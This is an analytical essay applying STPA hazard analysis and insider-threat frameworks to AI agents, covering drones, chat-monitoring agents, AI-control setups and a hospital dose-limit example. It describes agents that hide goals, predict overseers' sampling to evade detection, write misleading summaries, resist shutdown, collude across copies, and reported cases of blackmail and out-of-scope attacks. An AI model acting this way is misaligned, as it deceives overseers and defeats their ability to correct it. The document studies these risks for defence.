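Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The designers can express what they want from the controller only through r. Senczyszyn and colleagues write that the reward function "implicitly defines all objectives, including safety". If the reward function alone determined the controller's objectives, a wrong objective would always be the result of a wrong r.

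Their example is a small drone that delivers packages in a forest. It must fly no faster than 15 metres per second, stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and deliver each package within half a metre of the target. They define losses and hazards as in ordinary STPA, but they can't usefully diagram the inside of the controller because a single network turns the sensor readings into actions. They train the policy on the whole mission for 20 million steps, then evaluate it separately on three phases: takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing.

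They look for loss scenarios by experiment. They add noise to the drone's sensors, block up to half of its field of view, delay its responses, thicken the fog and raise the wind to 40 miles per hour. Because they can't tell from the network why it chose an action, they look for statistical links between these conditions and unsafe actions.

The engineers use the findings to set operating limits, which confine the drone to conditions in which it has performed safely, and to change the training. If the drone lands badly in wind, for instance, they might train it in more wind, increase the wind gradually, and penalise hard landings. They then test it again and repeat the cycle until it meets the safety criteria. Senczyszyn and colleagues don't claim that this gives a formal guarantee for an arbitrary neural network.

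This is a sensible way to deal with a clumsy controller, and it would probably catch some wrong objectives too. It tracks how often the drone completes its task and how close it comes to obstacles, so a drone that circled for points like the boat would fail.

A drone with the coin agent's problem might well pass. Suppose the target was always in a clearing during training, and the drone learned to head for clearings. Noise, fog and wind all make the flight harder, but none of them moves the target out of the clearing. The drone could fly safely through every disturbance and still deliver packages to the wrong place in service. To find this flaw, the analyst needs tests in which the intended goal and a plausible rival goal call for different actions. The analyst has to think of the rival goal first, and the list of disturbances doesn't help with that.

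### What retraining leaves uncertain

Recording the objective as a control algorithm flaw gives most of the work to the developer. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* describes one control structure for developing a system and another for operating it, with communication between them. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, must tell airlines what its safety analysis assumed about how they would operate the aircraft, and the airlines report back on how it performs. The military base, like an airline, is the operator. It can't change the reward that shaped its drone agent, but it can ask the developer what the training rewarded, keep the agent within the conditions it was tested in, or choose another model.

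Suppose the developer does retrain the agent. Engineers find that it suppresses alerts in their tests, so they add a penalty for every alert it misses there. A policy that reports every unidentified person would avoid the penalty. So would one that does this only in situations that resemble the tests and keeps alerts rare everywhere else. Both earn the same reward, so the reward does not favor the first. The engineers can't tell from the test results which one they have.

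A network could follow the second policy without scheming if it had learned "report people in this kind of scene". The problem gets worse if the model can recognise a test. A delivery drone responds to wind the same way whether or not an engineer is measuring its response, but Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far less often in runs where it wrote that it was in a test. For a controller like that, being tested is one of the conditions that affect its behaviour, and operating limits derived from tests can't easily include it.

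How useful the control algorithm entry is therefore depends on the controller. For a small policy that can't represent its testers, it is probably the right entry and nearly complete, as long as the tests distinguish the intended goal from other goals the policy might have learned. For a language model agent, the entry still identifies something worth fixing, but the usual evidence that the fix worked is much weaker.

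### The supervisor's false belief

The analyst can also look one level up, at the person in charge of the agent. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, by Steve Barrett and colleagues, treats a human as the controller and the AI as part of the controlled process. The human's commands include changing the AI's instructions, adding safeguards, replacing the model and shutting it down.

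One row of Barrett and colleagues' table of causes covers an AI whose goals differ from the ones its designer intended and its controller assumes. They classify this as a failure of the controller's process model. The human controller can keep the AI running or use a kill switch, and the unsafe control action is failing to stop it or letting it run for too long.

When the analyst examines the operator instead of the drone agent, the unsafe control action changes from the missing alert to leaving the agent on watch, and the missing alert becomes missing feedback to the operator. The loss scenario might read: "The operator leaves the agent on watch while it is suppressing alerts, because the operator believes it reports every unidentified person, and nothing in its trials or daily reports indicated otherwise."

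Barrett and colleagues describe three ways in which a supervisor could come to hold such a belief:

| The model's goal | What the supervisor believes | What is true | Why testing didn't reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified | Training optimised the model for X | The reward was for X′, because X is hard to specify | The tests don't distinguish X from X′ |
| Mislearned | The model pursues X | The model learned in training to pursue Y | On the test cases, the model's behaviour looks right |
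| Concealed | Testing has verified the model's goals | The model behaves well when it expects scrutiny and pursues its own goal when detection is unlikely | The model recognises the evaluation and adjusts to it |

STPA's standard prompts may not lead an analyst to these scenarios. Leveson and Thomas suggest checking a controller's beliefs about the process's present state, capabilities, past behaviour and likely future behaviour, among other things, but don't mention the process's goals. Barrett and colleagues add goals to the list, along with whether the AI understands its own situation and whether it deceives. Goals are a real addition because a supervisor can be right about everything an agent has done so far and still be wrong about what it is trying to do.

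Leveson and Thomas warn analysts not to stop at a flawed process model, such as a supervisor's false belief, because that alone doesn't show what safeguard to add. The analyst also has to find out why the belief is false. The feedback may have been wrong, the controller may have misread it, it may have arrived late or not at all, or the system may never have provided it.

When a goal is misspecified or mislearned, the system usually provides no feedback that would reveal the error. No test distinguishes the intended goal from the actual one, so the fix is to build such a test, as it was for the delivery drone. When a model conceals its goal, the supervisor does receive feedback, but the model being observed has made it misleading. More tests of the same type would give the supervisor more evidence for the same false belief.

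This analysis does not have to blame the operator. It is useful to ask France's question of why it seemed appropriate to leave the agent running. If the agent had passed its trials and its reports looked normal, most competent operators would have left it running too. The analyst can then concentrate on what evidence the operator received and how they could have obtained better evidence in time to act.

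### What Barrett and colleagues leave out

Barrett and colleagues state that they don't address alignment, the problem of giving an AI the intended goals. They assume an AI has the wrong goals and ask how the control around it could fail. They consider only the period when the system is in operation, and in their view, inspecting a model's internals and testing it for deception belong mainly to development. Their analysis therefore leaves out the methods most likely to correct or reveal a wrong objective.

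They also exclude systems in which an AI is itself an automated controller, so their table doesn't cover the wargame's drone agent, which issues mission commands. To apply the table, an analyst would have to treat the agent, the flight control system and the drones as a single controlled process under the operator. This would hide the agent's commands to the drones, and the analyst needs to see those commands to look for a flawed control algorithm.

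People who subvert control are excluded too, whether they work inside the system or attack it from outside, but an AI that hides its goals is included. Oddly, if the agent altered the daily reports to keep the operator calm, the case would be in scope as a flaw in the operator's process model, but if an employee at the base did the same thing for the same reason, it would be out of scope.

Limits like these are reasonable for a narrow first study, and Barrett and colleagues call their table preliminary. Their only evidence that it works is a hypothetical example they analysed themselves, and they did not compare their approach with others. The example does show that an analyst can describe hidden goals in STPA's ordinary vocabulary, but it gives little indication of how many scenarios involving hidden goals a different team would find.

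### One goal, two kinds of loss scenario

Barrett and colleagues also list divergent goals as a cause within the controlled process, where an AI with its own goals ignores the human's commands. In STPA this is the other family of loss scenarios, in which the controller's correct command has no effect. The row in their table mixes the two families. They label it an unsafe control action by the human, but they describe an AI that obeys only when obeying suits its goals or doesn't interfere with them.

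The two cases need different repairs. If the operator never presses the switch because they trust the agent, better information could prevent the loss. If the operator presses the switch but the agent has arranged to keep running, the operator already knew enough, and the base needs a switch that works without the agent's cooperation. An analyst who records only the operator's false belief may spend the whole budget on monitoring and leave the operator unable to stop the agent.

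In their worked example, Barrett and colleagues often record both causes together. A national intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag any bomb attack they are planning. Human overseers sample the flagged and unflagged chats and compare them with news from other sources. In one scenario, training has taught the agent to value privacy so highly that it doesn't flag chats when doing so would identify the people involved. In another, the agent absorbs misinformation online, decides that a certain group is harmless whatever its members write, and manipulates information so that the overseers' samples don't reveal what it is ignoring. In both, the agent is working badly and the overseers have a false picture of it.

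In two further scenarios, correcting the agent is dangerous. In one, the overseers tell the agent to flag every chat that contains a particular term. The agent learns that this will overwhelm the human reviewers with false alarms, and it doesn't comply. The overseers notice and force it to obey, which can make a real threat more likely to go unnoticed. To them, this looks much the same as the agent that values privacy too highly. A supervisor who knows only that the agent ignores an instruction can't tell whether to overrule the agent, so an accurate process model has to include the agent's reasons.

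### When the agent can predict the check

Checking more often usually corrects a false belief. Suppose the chat-monitoring agent suppresses 20 real threats, and the overseers read a random 5% of the unflagged chats and recognise any threat they read. Their chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Reading 10% raises it to about 88%.

In another of Barrett and colleagues' scenarios, the agent knows enough about the sampling method to predict which outputs the overseers will check. It complies on those and misbehaves on the rest. If it predicts perfectly, the overseers have no chance of finding a suppressed threat, whether they read 5% of the chats or 10%. Doubling the sample makes things worse, because every clean chat they read gives them more confidence in the agent.

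STPA can represent the defect in this check. The overseers' feedback passes through a channel that the agent can anticipate, and an analyst who traces that channel may recommend hiding the sampling method from the agent or relying more on the outside sources. But STPA gives the analyst no reason to trace the channel again after the repair and ask what the agent will now do differently. A faulty sensor would not require this second analysis, because a sensor doesn't try to get around a repair.

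Leveson and Thomas describe automated controllers that contain a model of their human supervisor, such as a car that monitors its driver for drowsiness. They treat that model as one more thing that may be wrong and cause an unsafe action. In the chat-monitoring case, the unsafe behaviour is possible because the agent's model of its overseers is accurate. Writing only that the overseers are mistaken doesn't prompt an analyst to look for this. The analyst also has to treat the agent as something that may deliberately work around its supervisors, like the coding agent that plants backdoors in the software it writes in a scenario Simon Mylius analysed with STPA in 2025.

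## Representing the model as an insider

Security staff call an employee who works around their supervisors an insider threat. An analyst can apply the same label to a trained model and so treat it as a source of harm in its own right. The last two representations treated it as a faulty part or as the subject of a supervisor's mistaken belief. The label relies on two security terms, "threat source" and "insider", and a model doesn't fit the definition of either neatly.

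### Four kinds of threat source

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security guidance for federal agencies. Its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) defines a threat source as either an intent and a method aimed at exploiting a vulnerability, or a situation and a method that may exploit one by accident. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat source could exploit. Under this definition, a flood can be a threat source because malice isn't required.

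NIST sorts threat sources into four types and asks the analyst to rate them differently:

| Type | What it covers | What the analyst rates |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | People, groups, organisations or states that seek to exploit an organisation's dependence on its information systems | Capability, intent and targeting |
| Accidental | People who make mistakes in their everyday work | Range of effects |
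| Structural | Equipment or software that fails through ageing, exhausted resources or conditions outside the expected range | Range of effects |
| Environmental | Natural disasters, and failures of infrastructure that the organisation doesn't control | Range of effects |

Insiders appear only in the adversarial row. An administrator who wipes a server is an adversarial source if they did it out of spite and an accidental source if they typed the wrong command.

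The drone agent that learned to keep alerts rare is hard to place among NIST's threat sources. It is an odd adversary because it isn't trying to exploit the base's dependence on its computers. The accidental row covers people's mistakes, but the agent did exactly what it had learned to do. The structural row looks closest because NIST lists controllers and mission-specific software there, but it covers failures from ageing or abnormal operating conditions, and this software is running normally. Environmental sources are outside the organisation's control, whereas the base chose to install the agent.

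NIST offers its four types as a starting point for organisations to adapt, and other definitions are looser. NIST's online glossary includes a definition from another of its reports, in which a threat source is either a malicious person or "an unintended or unavoidable situation", such as a technical failure. An objective that nobody meant the model to have is an unintended situation. A model can therefore be a threat source under existing definitions, and the dispute is about whether it should be grouped with malicious people or with technical failures.

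How the agent is classified affects the rest of the assessment. NIST uses the adversary's intent, capability and targeting to estimate how likely an attack is, and historical data to estimate how likely other events are. It also lets an organisation drop attacks that no identified adversary could carry out. If the base classifies its agent under technical failures and has no human adversary with access to the mission server, it could drop every deliberate misuse of that server, including misuse by the agent.

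An analyst doesn't have to choose a single threat source, since NIST accepts that several can cause the same event. Its example is a server that goes offline because of an outside attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's error, a hardware fault or a power cut. For a missing alert at the fence, the analyst could similarly list a jammed radio, a software bug and the agent's own objective.

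### Rating a model as an adversary

NIST's three adversary ratings each run from very low to very high, with a matching score from 0 to 10. Capability covers expertise, resources and the opportunity to mount successful attacks. Intent combines how much damage the adversary wants to do with how much it cares about being detected. Targeting is about how specifically and persistently the adversary picks its victim. Applied to three of the cases so far, the scales give roughly these results:

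| | Drone agent that withholds alerts | Agents that attacked Hugging Face | Gemini 3.1 Pro in the fictional research project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Unclear, since staying quiet takes no expertise | High: hundreds of agents coordinated a successful break-in | Unclear: it altered a training run it could already reach |
| Intent | No level fits | Low to moderate: they wanted information about the scorer and hid mainly from the scorer | High: it undermined a decision about the project and often hid this |
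| Targeting | Very low | Moderate or high: they went after one company for what it might reveal | High: it picked out one run in a project it knew from the inside |

The intent row is the hardest to apply to a model. Even at the lowest level, with a score of zero, NIST describes an adversary who seeks to take over, disrupt or deface the organisation's systems. This works for people because an analyst rates them only after deciding that they are adversaries, but an analyst assessing a model is still trying to find out whether it is one. NIST's glossary offers a way around this by counting anyone who conducts harmful activities as an adversary, whether or not they intend to, but that definition would also include employees who cause harm by accident.

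Gemini looks easier to rate, because Lynch and colleagues' transcripts show its reasoning, its actions and what it told the team. But the transcripts cover only one scenario. A human spy would still be a spy after moving to a new office, whereas nobody knows whether Gemini would still be willing to deceive on another project. The rating therefore applies only to Gemini in that scenario, and a risk assessor needs one for the situation being assessed.

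The capability scale has a different weakness. It measures skill and resources, whereas an insider's main advantage is access. An agent that can already issue mission commands needs very little expertise to misuse them.

General threat models for AI agents have similar gaps. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an adversary by position, knowledge, goal and persistence, which are also sensible ways to describe a model. But the only positions it includes are an outsider, a user with limited legitimate access, and someone who compromises a supplier. It also lists six kinds of actor, from the developer to other agents, whose honesty a defender shouldn't take for granted, but not the agent under analysis. Yet it counts misaligned agents among the most damaging attacks.

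The closest thing to a real rating is in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. The report assesses whether those agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Motive here means only whether the agents might attempt harmful actions, so METR didn't have to determine what they wanted. Opportunity means whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards. Part of the rating therefore depends on the controls around the adversary, which STPA would examine, rather than on the adversary itself.

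METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. It expected that to change substantially within months. The companies gave METR unusual access, including to the models' raw reasoning, but they could redact information and withdraw silently. METR says it sometimes held back unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. "Plausibly" is an informed judgement, and an analyst would have to guess to convert it into a likelihood.

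Of the four types, only the adversarial one involves what NIST calls threat shifting. Adversaries respond to safeguards by changing the timing, targets, resources or methods of their attacks. Fires don't do this, so their past frequency is a fair guide to the future. If a model adjusts to the safeguards it detects, its record under the old safeguards may be a poor guide to its behaviour under new ones. An analyst who can't decide how to rate a model's intent can still ask whether it adjusts in this way, and experiments can help answer that.

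### The official definition and Apollo's argument

Insider threat has a separate official definition, which is broader than NIST's table suggests. In 2012 the US National Insider Threat Task Force described it as the danger that someone will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. This does not require malice, so it covers a careless official who leaves secret papers on a train and someone who leaks documents in the sincere belief that it is right, as well as spies.

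In June 2026, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, built on this definition in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, written with the AI Policy Network. Apollo reduces insider risk to authorised access and actions that can damage national security, whether or not the insider intends the damage. It argues that AI models in government meet both conditions.

Access is the better-supported half of the insider comparison. Models now run on classified US military networks. More than 1.3 million people have used the military's GenAI.mil platform, where staff can build agents that work with some of the most sensitive unclassified data. Apollo compares this access to that of people like Terry Childs, a network engineer who had legitimate control of San Francisco's city network and locked the administration out of parts of it.

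Apollo relies mostly on tests for evidence of harmful actions, and matches what models did in them to the categories that insider programmes already use. A model that secretly reports its employer to outsiders would be leaking if the material were classified. Sabotage could count as an intentional cyber threat or, at best, an unintentional one. Models also make ordinary mistakes, which could spill secrets. Apollo concludes that the insider risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people.

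This is convincing about consequences, because a leaked document does the same damage no matter who leaked it, but it shows much less about causes. Apollo's total includes both misaligned actions and mistakes, which the official definition allows. But a definition that broad would also cover a badly written backup program with too many permissions, if the program were a person.

Apollo wants officials to reconsider the word "person" in definitions of insiders. Most existing rules define insiders as people or personnel, so insider programmes may not cover models at all. Apollo suggests that this gap could make models riskier than human staff, who already face vetting and monitoring. That would follow only if ordinary software safeguards, such as access controls and logging, didn't already provide some of the same protection, and Apollo doesn't compare these safeguards with the vetting and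 monitoring of staff.

An STPA-Sec analyst who uses the word "insider" should be careful about which definition they are using. NIST treats insiders as adversaries, while the task force also includes people whom NIST would classify as accidental. If two analysts both wrote "the agent is an insider" in a loss scenario, one could mean a saboteur and the other a well-meaning agent that makes mistakes. They would then probably disagree about whether clearer instructions could help.

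### Warning signs

Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer propose a definition closer to the saboteur. Their 2025 commentary for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, is titled *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*. It describes an insider as a person who betrays trust by exploiting, or intending to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. They think the definition works for AI if "person" is replaced with "entity". The agents that attacked Hugging Face arguably fit, since they used their internet access in a way that many of them knew was out of scope. The drone agent fits badly, because withholding alerts is a poor way of doing its job and not a separate purpose.

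Martin and Mercer divide protection into what an organisation does before trusting someone, such as screening, and what it does afterwards, such as continuous monitoring. Governance and risk management underpin both. They think the same scheme would apply to AI, but monitoring only helps if the people doing it know what to look for. Practitioners already struggle to identify reliable early signs of trouble in people, and much of personnel security rests on custom, with little solid evidence. Martin and Mercer say it is even harder to know what would count as a sign in an AI system.

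If an official with access to secrets runs up gambling debts, a security officer may worry, because debt has given other officials a reason to sell secrets. Models have a much shorter history, and familiar human motives such as debt don't apply to them. Martin and Mercer could point to few publicised cases in 2025, one of them a robot that "kidnapped" 12 other robots. There are more cases after the summer of 2026, but they come from a handful of test environments and aren't yet enough to build a profile.

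They also expect AI insiders to avoid detection better than people do, because AI systems can take in more information and spot more patterns in it. The evidence so far is mixed. The agent in AISI's tests covered its tracks when challenged, but the Hugging Face attackers gave little thought to hiding from humans.

Models are arguably easier to read than people. An employer cannot see an employee's thoughts, but METR read the reasoning of agents that wrote, in effect, that their target was out of bounds and then attacked it anyway. That is a much clearer warning than an employee's gambling debt. However, METR was reading after the event and knew which attack to look for. A monitor would have to find the same sentence among a great many harmless ones in time to act on it, and what a model writes may not be what drives its behaviour.

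### An STPA of an agent with unknown trustworthiness

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) treats the model as a possible insider from the beginning. In its scenario, an AI company uses a language model agent of unknown trustworthiness to help with its own research. The agent runs experiments on valuable code, reads and writes files in a local store, and browses the web.

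The company has a weaker model, which it considers incapable of scheming, review the agent's work. A second copy of the agent also reviews the work, though it might collude with the first. Suspicious work goes to a human auditor, or to a trusted model that can rewrite it. Software passes tasks and results between them, and a team of developers called the Blue Team maintains the safeguards and can shut everything down. Mylius takes this arrangement from an existing proposal for how a company could argue that such an agent is safe to use.

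The analysis lists six losses, all to the company: intellectual property, research productivity, reputation, money, legal compliance and ability to operate. Mylius works through the method for the first loss. He describes four of the 18 hazards: the agent sends sensitive data outside the company, sets up unauthorised communication channels, conceals data in harmless-looking output, or plants backdoors.

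All four hazards name the agent, against the handbook's advice. "The agent sends sensitive data outside" leaves out a researcher who emails code to a friend, whom "sensitive data reaches someone outside the company" would also cover. Mylius started from a threat model that already treated the agent as suspect, before the first step of STPA. That is reasonable for a demonstration about one agent, but a company that wanted to protect its code from everybody would need the broader wording.

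Mylius develops loss scenarios for four unsafe control actions, which he chose to show a range of causes. One of them is about the company itself. The Blue Team detects the agent trying to send data out, but delays the shutdown because the company wants to finish important research. Mylius gives four causes for the delay:

- The company's goal of fast research conflicts with its security procedure.
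- The team wrongly believes that it can safely finish the task under closer monitoring.
- Security staff lack the authority to force a shutdown when research managers resist.
- The people deciding underestimate what a leak would cost compared with a delay.

The agent keeps running, the data gets out, and the company has taught itself that deadlines can override security.

Another scenario is an ordinary software bug. The software layer that connects the system's components orders the agent's memory to be wiped between tasks, but the wipe doesn't complete. In the handbook's terms, the command was correct but had no effect. The agent then carries information from one task to the next, which the designers meant to prevent. The causes are the bug, too little testing, a process model that assumes the command always works, and the lack of any check that the memory is empty.

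In the remaining two scenarios, the agent itself gets around its oversight.

Mylius treats the agent's intent as background and never lists it as a cause, even in the scenarios where the agent is evading its overseers. The causes he lists include designers' assumption that the agent would behave, limits that nobody set, and monitoring that wasn't set up to detect the right thing. The only conflicting goals he records as a cause are the company's, in the delayed shutdown.

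Mylius applies STPA to AI control, an approach in which safeguards are meant to hold even if the model is trying to defeat them. Because the approach assumes the agent might be hostile, the analyst doesn't need to explain why it would be or rate its intent on NIST's scale. The resulting list is also useful if the agent turns out to be harmless, because a company whose security team has too little authority has a problem either way.

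Assuming the worst can reduce productivity, though. Mylius lists lost productivity as a loss, and his unsafe control actions include shutting the agent down when no data has leaked and keeping it shut down for too long. A company can prevent every leak by the agent by never using it. To decide how much research to give up, managers need some idea of how likely the agent is to betray them, which the analysis isn't designed to estimate.

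Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured analysis may miss. He adds that other systematic methods might find the same ones, and his comparison is with a safety argument that was not meant to be exhaustive. The study is one analyst's worked example, and it gives more evidence about what STPA can express than about how well it performs.

### Where the comparison with employees breaks down

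Like an employee, an agent has credentials and knowledge of the organisation, and someone deliberately placed it inside the defences. WorkOS, a software vendor, makes this comparison for agents that drift from what their users wanted, and thinks most of the insider analogy holds. But the methods organisations use to manage human insiders depend on other characteristics, several of which apply poorly to agents.

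Vetting a new employee relies on years of independent evidence from sources such as former employers, tax records and friends. A model's history consists only of its training and tests, both produced by its developer. However, an employer can put a model through thousands of trials, which is impossible with a job applicant. Apollo recommends adversarial tests in the specific setting where the model will work. But the model may recognise that it is being tested, and a good score applies only to the version tested.

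Vetting also assumes that people are separate risks. Suppose that each of 100 employees independently has a 1% chance of turning against the organisation. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, but the chance that two particular employees both do is 1 in 10,000. This is why organisations require two signatures for dangerous actions. If the employees are instead 100 copies of one model that has a 1% chance of having a bad objective, and the copies always behave alike, there is a 99% chance that none has a bad objective and a 1% chance that all do, so a second signature from another copy adds no protection.

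In practice, copies of a model don't always behave alike, and some agents that could have joined the attack on Hugging Face did not. But most of the attackers were copies of one model, so they were far from independent. Mylius allows for this by treating the second copy of the agent as a monitor that might collude.

Insider programmes track individuals. *The New Insider* (2026), by Dor Sarig of the security vendor Pillar Security, argues that they assume one identity per person, human working speed, personal consequences and predictable behaviour, and that these assumptions fail for agents. An agent may exist as many copies at once, share credentials with others, or disappear when its task ends, so it is unclear whether the insider is the model, one copy of it, or one session. If the base revokes the access of a drone agent that misbehaved and starts a fresh copy, the replacement is the same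 model, with whatever objectives it learned in training.

Engineers can give each agent its own credentials, which helps them find out which one did what. SC Media's *The next insider threat doesn't have a pulse*, a trade-press commentary, objects that an agent with perfect credentials can still behave badly. This is equally true of people, because credentials are meant to identify whom to question, not to show whether someone will behave well.

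**Deterrence.** Most employees who are tempted to steal secrets know that they could lose their jobs or go to prison. Nobody can imprison a model, and threatening it with replacement or a penalty may make things worse. The threat of replacement led to the blackmail in Anthropic's experiments, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face went looking for the scorer because they expected a penalty.

People, too, arguably often respond to deterrence by committing second crimes to cover up first ones. Training might also serve the purpose of punishment by making harmful behaviour less common before deployment. But a training penalty changes the model itself, whereas the threat of prison deters employees because they know about it and can weigh it up. An organisation that relies on its staff's fear of being caught should not assume that its AI agents share that fear.

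**Personal motive.** Human insiders often want something for themselves, such as money or revenge. Some models in the blackmail tests may have been trying to avoid being switched off, but the incidents of July 2026 look more like agents that would do anything to finish or pass a task. WorkOS thinks the part of insider security that doesn't transfer automatically is the part designed to catch someone with a motive. *The Unwitting Accomplice Behind the Modern Insider Threat*, from ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals, goes further and says that AI systems don't need a motive to cause a catastrophe, because excessive permissions and poor oversight are enough.

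Apollo would presumably reply that the official definition never required a motive. That is true of the definition, but insider programmes also try to notice employees who are heading for trouble and step in early, perhaps by helping with debts or settling a grievance. Apollo lists this kind of engagement among the measures that governments should adapt for AI.

For an agent, stepping in early would probably mean changing its situation. Some of the tests in which agents went furthest out of bounds were impossible or nearly so, partly because the people who wrote them made mistakes. A manager who gave an employee an impossible target and the keys to the building, then left them unsupervised, would expect some of the blame for what followed.

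## What intentional action by the model adds to the loss scenarios

An agent can issue the same harmful command because it is confused, because it has been deceived, or because its only goal is to finish its task. The example below uses an invented hospital so that the command and its circumstances can stay the same while the reason for the command changes.

### A dose limit in a hospital

Suppose software controls a hospital's locked drug cabinets. When a nurse requests a drug, the software checks the request against the patient's prescription and against the drug's daily dose limit per patient, which is there to catch wrong prescriptions. Staff report problems with the software as tickets. An AI agent reads each ticket, works out a change to the settings and writes a summary for an engineer, who approves or rejects the change. The agent applies the approved changes. Every night a test service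 runs sample requests on a copy of the software with the current settings. The engineer can roll the settings back at any time.

The loss is the death or serious injury of a patient. The hazard is that a patient receives more of a drug than is safe. The control structure has three controllers:

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | The agent and the settings | Approve, reject, roll back | The agent's summaries, test results |
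| Agent | The settings | Apply a change | Current settings, test results |
| Dispensing software | The cabinets | Release or refuse a dose | Cabinet contents, doses already released |

One unsafe control action is "The agent removes a dose limit while the software is in use". The condition "while the software is in use" is necessary because removing the limit during maintenance, with the cabinets locked, would harm nobody. It describes the true state of the hospital, as Leveson and Thomas require, not what the agent believes or wants. The engineer has corresponding unsafe control actions, such as approving the removal or rolling it back too late.

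### Four reasons for the same command

All four loss scenarios end with the agent removing the limit and the engineer having approved it.

- **A, the mistaken agent.** A ward complains that the software refuses a large dose that a doctor has properly prescribed. The agent finds a record showing that the hospital's prescribing system enforces the same limit, and removes the one in the dispensing software as a duplicate. In fact the hospital switched the other limit off last year and nobody updated the record. The engineer relies on the same record.
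- **B, the forged ticket.** An outsider with a stolen staff login files a ticket in the pharmacy's name, describing the limit as obsolete. The agent and the engineer both take the ticket to be genuine.
- **C, the knowing agent.** The developer's training rewarded the agent for closing tickets. The agent gets the ward's complaint, and it has an accurate picture of what the limit is for and that nothing else does the same job. Asking the pharmacy would keep the ticket open for days, so it removes the limit. Its summary is truthful, but the engineer approves it in a batch of forty changes without reading closely.
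- **D, the concealing agent.** This agent has the same training and the same knowledge, but in its summary it describes the limit as a duplicate of one in the prescribing system. The engineer reads the summary carefully and approves the change.

The mistaken agent and the concealing agent could write the same summary, so the engineer can't tell from the text whether the agent is wrong or lying.

Leveson and Thomas's categories separate some of these cases better than others. The mistake and the forgery both fall under the agent's process model and differ only in that someone planted the false information in the forgery. This fits Walsh and colleagues' view that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws. Requiring the agent to confirm with the pharmacy that another limit was in force would probably prevent both. The knowing agent falls under the control algorithm. The concealing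 agent needs two entries, one for its own control algorithm and one for the engineer's process model, and the categories don't show that the first caused the second.

Research on medical devices has concentrated on cases like the forged ticket. Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, focus on attackers who feed false data to a model in use, because they consider such attacks the easiest to carry out and the hardest to detect. The group had earlier examined 15 devices by hand and judged 11 susceptible, with possible consequences ranging from loss of vision to death. Although that count is based on known weaknesses in the technology rather than attacks on patients, it is a good reason for hospitals to take forged information seriously. There is no comparable count for the knowing or the concealing agent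 in a hospital. The nearest evidence is from other settings, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face knowing it was out of scope, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's false report about the training run it had altered.

### How the four compare

| | A: mistaken | B: forged ticket | C: knowing | D: concealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which feedback can the engineer trust? | All of it is sincere, but one record is out of date | Everything except what came from the ticket | Test results and the settings history; the summary happened to be true | Only what the agent can neither write nor alter |
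| Would testing reveal the cause? | Yes, if the engineer reruns the ticket with a correct record | Yes, if the engineer tries the agent on forged tickets | Yes, if the test sets closing the ticket against keeping the limit | Perhaps not, if the agent recognises the test |
| Does better information correct the behaviour? | Yes | Yes | No, the agent already had it | No, and it may help the agent write a better cover story |
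| Can several unsafe actions be linked? | Only by a shared mistake | Yes, by the outsider | Yes, by the habit of closing tickets | Yes, by the agent, and one action can hide another |

The testing row covers the cause because the effect is much easier to find. If one of the nightly sample requests is for an excessive dose, the test service will catch the missing limit in all four cases. The engineer then rolls the change back but still doesn't know whether to correct a record, look for a stolen login or stop using the agent.

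To find out, the engineer has to test the agent as well as the settings. The engineer could rerun the same ticket with an accurate record of the prescribing system. A mistaken agent would then leave the limit alone. If the agent still removes it, the engineer can arrange for the ticket to close whatever the agent does. If the agent then keeps the limit, closing the ticket was probably its reason for removing it. Ward and colleagues' definition of intention suggests this kind of test. Testing this way takes many runs, because a language model doesn't do the same thing every time, and it only works if the agent behaves the same way in a rerun as on the ward.

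The scenarios differ most clearly in whether giving the agent better information makes patients safer. It does for the mistaken agent and the forged ticket, but not for the other two, because in those the agent already understood the limit correctly.

A repair for one case can even make another worse. After a forgery, the hospital would sensibly make the agent check who sent each instruction. In one scenario in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, an AI abuses this kind of check by treating its real controller as an impostor and refusing the command. An agent that wanted to keep its ticket closed could dispute the engineer's rollback on the same grounds, which is a reason to give the engineer a rollback that doesn't pass through the agent.

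### Feedback that the suspect writes

The engineer learns about the change mainly from the agent that made it, which is a weakness even when the agent is honest. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes how a coding agent's explanation reaches the human reviewer together with the code. The reviewer reads the explanation before or alongside the code, and ends up confirming that the code does what the agent intended instead of judging it independently. Giving the reviewer more time doesn't remove this effect, because a careful reviewer reads the explanation too.

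That finding came from the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which is used to find ways that ordinary variation in everyday work can combine to cause a bad outcome without anything breaking. The analysis used public documents, without observation inside a company, so it doesn't show how strong the effect is. But it explains why the engineer in the concealing agent's case could read every word of the summary and still approve the change.

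An intention to conceal makes the agent's errors harder for the engineer to catch. A mistaken agent's summary repeats its own errors, which occur regardless of what the engineer checks and may be obvious. A concealing agent has a reason to misreport only the dose limit, and to choose the explanation the engineer is least likely to question. The rest of its summary may be excellent. Its record of accurate summaries then adds to the problem, because that record is why the engineer has stopped checking.

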